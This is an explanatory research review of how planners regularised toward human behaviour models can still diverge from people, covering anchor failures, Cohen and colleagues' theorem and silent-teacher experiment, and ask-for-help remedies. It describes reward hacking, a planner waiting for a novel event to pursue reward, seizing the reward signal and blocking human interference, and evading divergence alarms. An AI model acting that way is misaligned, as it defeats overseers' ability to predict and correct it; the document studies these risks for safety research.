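A planner that searches at decision time follows the formula more closely. On each turn, Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent takes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from the human model, scores their combinations with a value network, and computes a new policy from those scores. It does this even when the position has not come up before.

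Search has its own safeguard because it can only play actions on its list of candidates. Brief tree search has a similar limit. Jacob and colleagues found that, with 50 simulations per move in chess and Go, it sometimes never tried the move the human had played. A designer who lengthens the list of candidates weakens this safeguard, even without changing λ.

Search also relies on a learned value network, which has had the least training on rare states. The formula uses estimated values, so errors in those estimates increase divergence just as real differences in value do. Suppose that many actions are about equally likely and equally good, but their value estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. At λ = 0.1, the variance formula gives a divergence of about 0.125 nats, all due to estimation error.

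Errors confined to rare actions can do more harm and still escape ordinary checks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three outputs, which the base model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model correctly ranks the first output above the second, but it ranks the third, which is the least acceptable, above both. Reward and acceptability are still positively correlated across the base model's output, but the planner moves to the third output as λ falls.

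*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a general analysis of a similar case. Suppose 1% of a base model's outputs are bad, with a true value of −1 against 0 for the rest, and the reward model scores the bad ones at +1 and the rest correctly. Its average error is only 0.02. Bad outputs make up at least half of the planner's output when λ·ln 99 is at most 1, which has the same form as the λ·ln 19 condition in the two-action example. At λ = 0.1, they make up 99.6%.

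Checking more of the base model's typical outputs helps little. Suppose there are 100 distinct bad outputs, all equally likely, and experts label 7,100 outputs drawn from the base model. About 71 of those labels fall on bad outputs, but many are repeats, so they correct the scores of only about half of the 100. The planner then shifts to the uncorrected ones. By Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem, there is at least a 95% probability that it still produces bad outputs more than 96% of the time.

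A large departure can be the right decision. If the gap in the two-action example really is 1, the planner gains about 0.95 units over the anchor each time the critical state arises, and people would do better to copy it. Strong human players also depart from a model of typical play. But the divergence in the critical state is 3 nats whether the planner has found a better action or overrated a worse one, and an overseer who expected the usual action will be surprised in both cases.

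## What does the human model say where people have left little data?

The examples so far assumed that the anchor models people correctly, even in rare states. But training corrects the anchor only on states in the human records. In any other state, the anchor still gives every action a probability, because a neural network produces an output for any input, but there are no recorded choices to check those probabilities against. The anchor may give a high probability to an action that people would not take, which pulls the planner toward that action. Or it may spread its probability over many actions, which hardly restrains the planner.

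### Confident and wrong

Some networks become more confident as their input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each one. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to distance. The network exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so the growing gap soon produces near-certainty. If the scores of two actions differ by 0.1 for each unit of distance, the leading action has a probability of 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at 100. The theorem requires inputs that can grow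 without limit, so it does not directly cover camera images or chess boards.

For continuous actions such as steering, an anchor usually predicts a bell curve. The mean is its best guess at the human action, and the variance is how much it expects people to vary. If the planner's curve has the same variance σ² as the anchor's, the divergence is

KL(π‖τ) = (μ_π − μ_τ)² / (2σ²),

where μ_π and μ_τ are the two means. With means one unit apart, this is 2 nats at a standard deviation of 0.5 and 200 nats at 0.05. At λ = 0.1 the planner would pay 0.2 units of value in the first case and 20 in the second. Suppose that value rises by one unit for every unit added to the action. By the piKL formula, the planner's best mean then lies σ²/λ above the anchor's, which is 2.5 units for the wide anchor and only 0.025 for the narrow one. The planner with the narrow anchor copies it almost exactly, even if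 no person would endorse the action.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that neural anchors do narrow in this way. They fitted networks to demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, including 25 demonstrations of a five-fingered hand opening a door. The predicted variance was small along the demonstrated paths and close to zero elsewhere, where it should have been largest, and it kept falling as training continued. Fitting rewards a network for using its capacity on the demonstrated states, and does nothing to raise the variance elsewhere. Given a goal outside its demonstrations, the door-opening network produced a confident but incorrect path.

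False confidence also disrupts the planner's training. A planner learns in small steps by following the slope of its objective, and the penalty contributes λ·(a − μ_τ)/σ² to that slope. Rudner and colleagues prove that the slope grows without limit as the variance shrinks. For an action one unit from the anchor's mean, with λ = 0.1, the penalty contributes 0.4 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.05. The larger contribution can easily outweigh any difference in estimated value.

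To test this, they trained simulated walking robots with an anchor whose mean action earned 60% of the best possible performance. They set the anchor's variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the penalty and the slopes exploded, training became unstable, and the robots' returns dropped or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow. The mean was the same in every run, so the variance alone caused the damage.

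They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between a state and the recorded ones. Its variance grows with distance from the data. With this anchor, the door-opening planner reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while the best earlier method needed four times as many. A further test compared anchors that had the same mean but different variances. Copying the mean alone opened the door about 80% of the time. The planner succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from neural networks it never exceeded 20% and later got worse.

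Fixes that needed less computation did not work. The variance collapsed even though the network anchors in these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. Averaging several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions, and a training bonus for wider predictions still left the variance higher near the demonstrations than away from them. With a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and makes the slope grow as 1/σ instead of 1/σ², the door-opening planner still learned nothing useful. The Gaussian process is slower, because the computation needed to evaluate it grows with the square of the number of data points. With 15,000 points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12, and anchors for chess are trained on far more than 15,000 moves.

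Rudner and colleagues measured task success, so their results bear only indirectly on an overseer's forecasts. If the anchor is confident and the overseer can inspect it, they can easily predict that the planner will copy it, unless unstable training has damaged the planner. An overseer who instead asks what a sensible person would do will predict the wrong action. The divergence log won't reveal the error either, because the planner has barely moved from the anchor.

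### Diffuse

The Gaussian process avoids false confidence by having a wide variance away from the demonstrations. The penalty is therefore weak there, and the planner is free to look for reward. This is useful to an engineer who wants the planner to open a door, but it does very little for an overseer who wants human-like behaviour in unfamiliar states.

Suppose 20 actions are available and the anchor gives each a probability of 5%. The largest possible divergence is then ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which the planner reaches by always taking the same action. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for this is 0.3 units of value, so always taking an action that beats the average by more than 0.3 scores higher than copying the anchor. The anchor's equal probabilities cancel out of the piKL formula, leaving π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). If one action is better than the other 19 by 0.5, the planner takes it 89% of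 the time, and if it is better by 1, 99.9% of the time. The largest penalty grows slowly with the number of actions, reaching only 0.69 with 1,000 equally likely actions.

The penalty is also the same for every action. Always braking and always driving onto the pavement both incur a penalty of 3 nats, so the planner chooses between them on reward alone. An overseer could forecast the choice only by knowing the planner's value estimates, which are least reliable in rare states. An alarm set to go off at a local divergence of 4 nats would never do so in this state, and a planner may learn to seek such states out.

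It is hard to predict whether an anchor will be confident or diffuse in a given sparse state. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets of images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the overall frequency of each label in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms largely determined its output.

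In Kang and colleagues' networks, the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, the opposite of what Rudner and colleagues found. The kind of data may explain the difference, since a photograph contains thousands of numbers and the state of the door-opening task only 39. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet fully characterise when networks fall back on a constant prediction, and they found exceptions, such as images altered to mislead the network.

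An anchor that falls back on average behaviour can still put most of its probability on one action. If drivers hold their speed in 95% of recorded decisions, such an anchor gives a 95% probability to holding speed in front of an overturned lorry.

### How a planner drifts away from the data

A planner's own choices can lead it into states with little human data, even when no single choice is outlandish. Suppose it makes ten decisions in a row, each like the earlier two-action example with a value gap of 0.5. People take the better action 5% of the time, and the planner takes it 89% of the time. The planner would take the better action all ten times in about 30% of episodes, while people would do so in about one in 10 trillion. The resulting state is therefore unlikely to appear in any archive of human games or journeys.

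Researchers first studied this kind of drift in imitators, which leave the recorded states by mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the classic result that an imitator that errs with probability ε in the states its expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. One mistake can take it into states without data, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. Suppose ε is 0.1% and T is 100. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the imitator would average 0.1 mistakes per episode. If the first mistake caused a mistake at every later step, it would average about 4.9, within the theoretical limit of 10.

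In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches, and the learner is retrained on those answers. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the task, if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

Later theoretical results are more favourable to learning from records alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations an imitator needs does not have to grow with the length of the episode, provided that the imitator learns by maximising the probability of the expert's actions, its network can represent the expert, and the total reward has a fixed range. Experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game were consistent with this result. The guarantee is weaker for experts who vary their choices, as people do, and the number of demonstrations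 may have to grow with the square of the episode's length if the total reward can grow with that length.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the system damps disturbances and the expert is smooth and consistent. This is because the same demonstrations can fit two different systems, and controls that stabilise one may destabilise the other. The proof covers imitators that are smooth and vary little. In simulation, committing to several actions at a time avoided the problem. Ordinary behavioural cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

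How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained simulated robots to screw a leg onto a table and varied how many actions they carried out before looking again. Compounding errors strongly affected which number worked best with 100 demonstrations, but had only a modest effect with 200 to 1,000. A larger problem was that human demonstrators rely on memory. Robots that saw only the two latest camera frames could not tell how long they had been lining up the leg, so some hovered and repeated the approach without grasping it. An anchor can therefore misrepresent people even in well-recorded states if it lacks information that they used.

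The guarantees for imitators do not apply to planners. A better fit makes an imitator less likely to leave the demonstrated states by accident, but a planner leaves them whenever it estimates enough extra value elsewhere, and more records of ordinary behaviour do not change that. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead uses an imitator that abstains when its environment no longer behaves as it did in the demonstrations, though the method needs recordings from the new environment.

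There is some evidence that a human model keeps some human biases in positions unlike its training data. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a team of two chess programs, an early version of the human model Maia and the stronger Leela. At each move the experimenters chose at random between the two programs' recommendations, which could lead Maia into such positions. Most of the human biases they looked for still appeared in Maia's moves, although it showed no particular reluctance to move pieces backwards. The experimenters checked for general habits, not whether people would have chosen the same moves. The earlier Maia models also predicted moves much less accurately for players outside the skill levels they were built for, according to *Maia-2* (2024).

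### When people themselves are erratic

A diffuse anchor is not always a bad model, because people can be hard to predict too. Suppose that people spread their choices evenly over 20 moves in one chess position and all choose the same move in another. An anchor that gives each move 5% in both positions is exactly right about the first and badly wrong about the second. Yet its log loss, the average of −ln τ(a) over the moves people played, is 3.0 nats in both. In general,

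log loss = H(people) + KL(people‖anchor),

where H(people) is the entropy of human choices, a measure of how much they vary. Separating the two terms takes many people's choices in the same state or in very similar ones, and a sparse state does not supply them.

Some chess endgame positions recur thousands of times in human play, and computers have solved every position with up to six pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) compared human moves with those solutions and counted a move as a blunder if it gave away a guaranteed win or draw. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments.

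The difficulty of the position predicted blunders far better than the player's skill or the time left. On a sample in which half the decisions were blunders, predictions were 75% accurate using features of the position, 55% using players' ratings and 53% using the time left. A simple model fits the results well. It assumes that amateurs are about 15 times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder, and tournament players about 100 times. If 6 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the model gives blunder rates of 2.8% for amateurs and 0.4% for tournament players. If 18 of the 20 are blunders, the rates rise to 37.5% and 8%. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

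*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports a similar effect among professionals. It counts a move as an error if the Go program KataGo estimates that it loses more than three points. Professionals made almost no errors in the opening, but their error rate was 5–10% in the middle of the game and close to 15% near the end. Growing complexity, fatigue and time pressure are possible explanations.

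Even an accurate value estimate does not show how hard a position is for people. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 chess positions that the program Stockfish rates as almost exactly level. Human results still favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points, and the same sides tended to do better in a separate group of players. Players on the disfavoured side also took longer to think.

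A high-stakes decision can be easy. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found from thinking times that strong players in fast games think longest when the best moves are nearly equal in value, and decide faster when one move is clearly best. When an opponent takes a player's queen and the only good reply is to take back, a great deal depends on the move, but almost everyone finds it. An anchor with enough data can be very accurate in such a critical state.

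People make more mistakes under time pressure, and a human model without access to the clock can underestimate how many. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that the average loss per move rises from 60 to 136 hundredths of a pawn as players' clocks run down. In 183,426 positions where players were in serious time trouble, they blundered 11.6% of the time. A model without access to the clock blundered only 9.5% of the time, while one that could use the clock reached 11.4%, so most of the shortfall came from missing information. A standard accuracy test could miss this error, because the test set used for *Chessformer* leaves out positions that arise after either player first drops below 30 seconds.

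Matching the overall rate of blunders is easier than predicting individual ones. *Otter* (2026) reports that its model, which also uses the clock, still predicts too few blunders because they are rare and carry little weight in training. Even without this bias, a model's most likely move will usually be sensible, so an overseer who looks only at that move will underestimate how often people make mistakes.

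A planner can avoid rare human errors while diverging little from human play. If 11.6% of people blunder in a position and the planner never does but otherwise copies them, its divergence is ln(1/0.884), or 0.12 nats. If 90% of people blunder, the divergence is 2.3 nats. Good play therefore diverges most from human play in the positions that people find hardest.

An overseer may also struggle to predict what a person would do in those positions. Anderson and colleagues showed volunteers from online chess forums pairs of endgame positions and asked them in which one the player had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer model that relied mainly on the share of legal moves that were blunders was right 79% of the time.

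## Can a planner exploit what the human model does not know?

A human model with little data cannot rule out actions that people would never take, and a planner that searches for reward can find them. Cohen and colleagues studied this problem in theory and in an experiment with a language model. They concluded that a planner can stay close to a careful model of people while doing something no person would do, and that more human data helps very little.

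### Close to the anchor, far from people

Let h be the policy that people actually follow. The planner's divergence from people is

KL(π‖h) = KL(π‖τ) + E_π[ln(τ(a)/h(a))].

The planner's divergence from human behaviour, KL(π‖h), is the sum of two terms, where π is the planner's policy and h is the human one. The penalty limits the first term, KL(π‖τ), which measures the planner's divergence from the anchor τ, the model of human behaviour. The second term is how far the anchor overstates the human probability of each action, averaged over the planner's choices. Training the anchor reduces KL(h‖τ), which averages over human choices. An action that people almost never take hardly counts in that average, but the planner can choose it often.

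For example, suppose people take an action one time in a million and the anchor gives it one chance in a thousand. KL(h‖τ) is only 0.001 nats, so the anchor appears to match people very closely. A planner that takes the action half the time is 2.8 nats from the anchor and 6.2 nats from people. If people never take the action, the planner's divergence from people is infinite, which is the failure of the triangle inequality described earlier.

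Fitting the anchor so that KL(τ‖h) is small would at least rule out the infinite case, because the anchor could then give no probability to actions that people never take. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove guarantees for fitting a student policy to a teacher in this direction. But their methods need the teacher's probability for each action, and human records contain only the actions taken. For example, a record of a driver braking does not include the probability that she would have swerved.

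### A simple event that has never happened

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised anchor, a Bayesian imitator that treats every computer program as a possible account of how people choose. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The imitator adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicted the recorded human actions, then takes the weighted average of the programs' predictions as its own. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

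If every driver on record has stopped at red lights and no one has ever seen a blue traffic light, two programs fit the existing data equally well. One predicts that drivers always stop at red, while the other, ten bits longer, predicts that they stop at red until the first blue light appears and drive through red lights from then on. When a blue light does appear, the anchor gives about one chance in a thousand to driving through the next red light, so a planner that does so incurs 6.9 nats of divergence. Doing it again adds almost no divergence, because the anchor predicts from the whole history, including the planner's own actions, and the program that predicted stopping has now failed. The planner can therefore run red lights for the rest of its life with a total divergence of about 6.9 nats.

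The theorem extends this to reward-seeking planners in general. Let E be an event that has never happened and U the reward function, which may be flawed.

1. Take any program that predicts people. Write a modified version that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores above some target and follows it.
2. The modified version is at most Δ bits longer than the original. Δ covers the code needed to recognise E, to compute U, to set the target and to run the search.
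3. The modified version therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Both versions make the same predictions until E happens, so the data leave this ratio unchanged.
5. The same is true of every program, so the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The anchor gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
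6. Taking logarithms, the reward-seeking policy diverges from the anchor by at most Δ·ln 2 nats over the rest of the planner's life.

Δ does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved or how long the planner will run. If the extra code took 100 bits, the divergence would be at most 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per decision over a million decisions. The planner can also imitate the anchor exactly until E happens, then use its whole divergence budget.

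The size of Δ matters a great deal, but the theorem does not give a figure. The code to recognise E is short if E is simple, and a reward function that adds up reward signals is short too. The target is harder to assess, because the program needs it multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues point out that one can adjust the target to make this product a simple number, perhaps with some loss of reward. The remaining code implements a search tree and Bayes' rule. They call this code small, but it could plausibly take hundreds of bits. A lifetime budget of 10 nats is only about 14 bits, so it might well exclude the policy in the proof. A limit of 0.05 nats per decision would not exclude it for long, since it allows 500 nats, or about 720 bits, over 10,000 decisions.

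Whether a near-optimal policy is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with a planner that could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. They show that limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse than limiting KL divergence, which they do not blame for the problem. With a total variation limit of 0.01, a planner could move 1% of its probability onto the highest-reward plan, even if people never followed that plan and the anchor were a perfect copy of them.

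### Why more data barely helps

More data helps by turning new events into familiar ones. Once the records show drivers still stopping at red after a blue light, the program that predicted they would not stop loses its weight. The planner then has to wait for a different event. If the simple ones have already happened, the next may take more code to recognise, which raises Δ.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this protection builds up very slowly. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time.

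The proof relies on the event "it is now step T", which cannot have happened before step T and is about as complex as the number T. Most large numbers take many digits to specify, but some, such as a trillion, have very short descriptions, and there is always another such number still to come.

After two billion steps, though, the next very simple step number might be ten billion, and a planner that runs for fewer steps would never reach it. Other kinds of simple novelty probably matter more in practice. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

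In practice, anchors are neural networks, and some become overconfident away from their training data, which would give the planner less uncertainty to exploit. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that networks generalise well because they favour short programs, roughly as Solomonoff induction does. This argument doesn't guarantee that the theorem applies to neural networks, so the team tested a language model.

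### A teacher that learns to say nothing

In the experiment described earlier, a language model plays a teacher and earns reward when a student's replies sound positive. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, plays the student and is also the anchor for the teacher's words. Another model rates each student reply from 0 to 1, and the conversation ends after 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty with a constant weight, applied token by token as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning much. They therefore built a hard budget into the policy, with one output of the network setting how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats for the whole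 conversation and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Each reply earns its own reward, so many empty replies can earn more in total than a few cheerful ones. The teacher therefore benefited from staying silent, because the student continues whatever pattern it sees and often said nothing back. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or ensure that the student's replies were empty, but it still used almost its whole budget to move towards silence.

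The traffic-light example explains why most of the divergence came at the start and why longer conversations did not make silence rarer. Mixtral gives a low probability to a teacher's first silence, but after several silences it predicts more of them.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

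| Pair compared | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

The teachers with larger budgets were therefore worse but also simpler. An overseer who had read a few transcripts could easily predict the silence, but one who expected a teacher to behave like a person would not have predicted it.

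Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate, rather than measure, the planner's divergence from real people. With a budget of 10 nats, a planner can always produce behaviour that the anchor produces once in about 22,000 conversations. They doubt that human teachers meet a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often, so they infer that the planner is more than 10 nats from people. This inference is strongest if the planner falls silent in nearly every conversation. If it did so in only half of them, it could be just 10 nats from people even if human teachers did this once in two billion conversations.

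The experiment supports most of the theory's mechanism. The anchor gave noticeable probability to simple behaviour that people would probably not show, and the planner amplified it for a modest initial penalty. The experiment did not test the theory's further claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple because one can specify them as "maximise this reward", because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The planner also did not wait for an unprecedented event, and the team used only one anchor, so it could not test whether more human data would help. The harm was also mild, since at worst the teachers seemed condescending.

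Later studies have examined related claims in training where an automatic checker rewards answers it judges correct, so a model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a KL penalty limits how much the rate of such answers can change but does not determine whether it rises or falls. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training in one setting made these answers rarer. A stronger KL penalty, which preserves the anchor's faults as well as its strengths, cancelled the improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

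### An anchor that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of anchor, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It also keeps many models of people and weights them by how well they have predicted human actions, but for each action it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives, rather than an average. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the system asks a person to choose the action.

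Suppose three plausible models assign braking probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, and assign the rest to swerving. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any model assigns it, so it brakes 60% of the time, swerves 10% of the time and asks for help the remaining 30%.

A number α determines which models count as plausible. The system ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. In the traffic-light example, the program that predicts running red lights has about a thousandth of the weight. If α is 0.0001, the system keeps both programs. They disagree completely after a blue light appears, so stopping and driving through both get zero probability and the system always asks. If α is 0.01, it discards the less likely program and stops at red without asking.

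With this method, the anchor never overstates how often people take an action if the true human policy is one of the plausible models, because the lowest probability among those models cannot exceed the true one. The anchor's error in the earlier formula therefore can't be positive, so any planner within 10 nats of the anchor is also within 10 nats of people. The anchor gives zero probability to an action that people never take, so no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

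The true policy stays among the plausible models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its weight before any data. If w is one in a million, α has to be one in 100 million to make this 99%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often the system asks for help. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and there are A possible actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ A·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12).

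Because the sum is finite, requests must become rarer over time, but they need not stop. If θ_t fell as 1/√t, the sum of cubes would be only 2.6, but the system would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and continue making them indefinitely.

The bound is far too loose to be useful for planning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million possible models of the agent and an α of 10^(−14). If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The simulation is tiny, but it suggests the method can need far less help than the bound allows.

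### What the remedy costs

The guarantee depends on the true human policy being among the models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic, and give no general way to estimate w, which designers need in order to choose α. A class of models broad enough to include the policies of real people is too large to compute with. Cohen and colleagues therefore could not test their proposed anchor, and call for a major industry effort to build one.

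The obvious approximation is an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same records. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes a robotics scheme of this kind, EnsembleDAgger, which treats a situation as safe if the networks' actions are close to one another and to the expert's. The expert has to supply an action at every step, so the scheme does not reduce the demand for human attention. Networks trained on the same data may also share a blind spot and produce the same wrong action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

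Anchoring a planner to human behaviour can also limit its performance. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another argued that people can judge results further from their experience than they can judge actions. For example, they might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps behind it. An anchor that forbids everything people might not do would forbid some of those steps. Cohen and colleagues concede this, and expect their approach to allow decently superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

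### Versions that could run

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a similar rule that works with existing models. The algorithm draws a candidate output from one of several models, then accepts it with a probability that depends on the average of the few lowest probabilities the models assign to it. If it rejects R candidates in a row, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest models. The user has to assume how many models are safe but does not need to know which ones.

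With three models, two of them safe, if the safe models share 20% of their probability, the chance that the algorithm fails to answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting that chance below 1% takes 44 rounds, which could make an unsafe output 44 times as likely as from the safe models. In a small test, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never chose a picture with a hidden number, and the share of prompts it left unanswered fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

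The method needs models that often agree, and even harmless language models may overlap very little in the long texts they are likely to produce. It seems better suited to choosing between a few actions, such as braking or continuing. However, the guarantee covers one output at a time, and the risk can build up over many. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models identified as unsafe for a given task.

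Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) also let the system ask for help, but without the Bayesian machinery. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they prove that, in the worst case, any system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its human mentor could always avoid one. They then show that a system can become both safe and self-sufficient if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and a safe action in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. The second condition excludes much of the traffic-light problem by assumption, because it limits how much a small change in the situation can affect the outcome of a person's choice.

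*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also earn reward where some mistakes are permanent. Its bound on the reward lost relative to the mentor over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 with one dimension and 530,000 with ten, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions.

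In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the human anchor. Their agent maximises reward, but its model of the world allows for a very large loss that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, anything new offers the agent little gain and, according to its model, could bring that loss. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, it hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. This addresses the strategy of waiting for a simple novelty, but the agent still relies on a form of Solomonoff induction that no computer can run. It also has no reason to act like a person between requests for help, so an overseer would lose the familiar behaviour that the anchor was meant to provide.

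Designers can instead apply the same caution to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. A language model trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, while the penalty still helped with an ordinary reward model. The method reduces the incentive to exploit errors in the reward, but it does not make the planner's choices more humanlike.

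Asking for help also takes time, which a planner may not have in an emergency. If a person takes five seconds to understand the scene and answer, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. The guarantees from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda and from both papers led by Plaut assume that the mentor's choice arrives before the system has to act. A real car would need a fallback, such as braking to a stop, which its designers would have to choose in advance for situations that no one has seen.

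## What has been measured in chess, Go and Diplomacy?

Board games are a good place to test the theory because there are records of millions of human games, the rules fix the reward, and strong programs can estimate the value of each move. Several teams have studied whether a planner can become stronger and still play like people on average, and they have mostly found that it can. Far fewer have looked at where the planner still departs from human play.

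### Adding search to a human model

Jacob and colleagues ran tree search on top of four models of human play: three versions of Maia, each a model of Lichess players at one rating level, and a model they trained on about 73,000 professional Go games. They used 50 simulations per move and varied the constant c, which sets how strongly the human model steers the search. The table shows how often the top choice matched the person's move, with a standard error of about 0.1 points.

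| Human model | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 (chess) | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia1500 (chess) | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia1900 (chess) | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Professional Go | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search predicted human moves better than the human model alone when the anchor was firm, but worse when it was weak. Moderate search (c = 2) also made the two strongest models much better players. They won 88% of games against the same models without search in both chess and Go. Lowering c to 0.5 raised the win rate to 94% in chess and 96% in Go, but made play less human-like. Versions of the Go program KataGo, which has no human anchor, matched professional moves only 35–43% of the time.

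The gain was larger in slower games. For players rated 1900, it grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games, which fits the idea that people plan more when they have more time.

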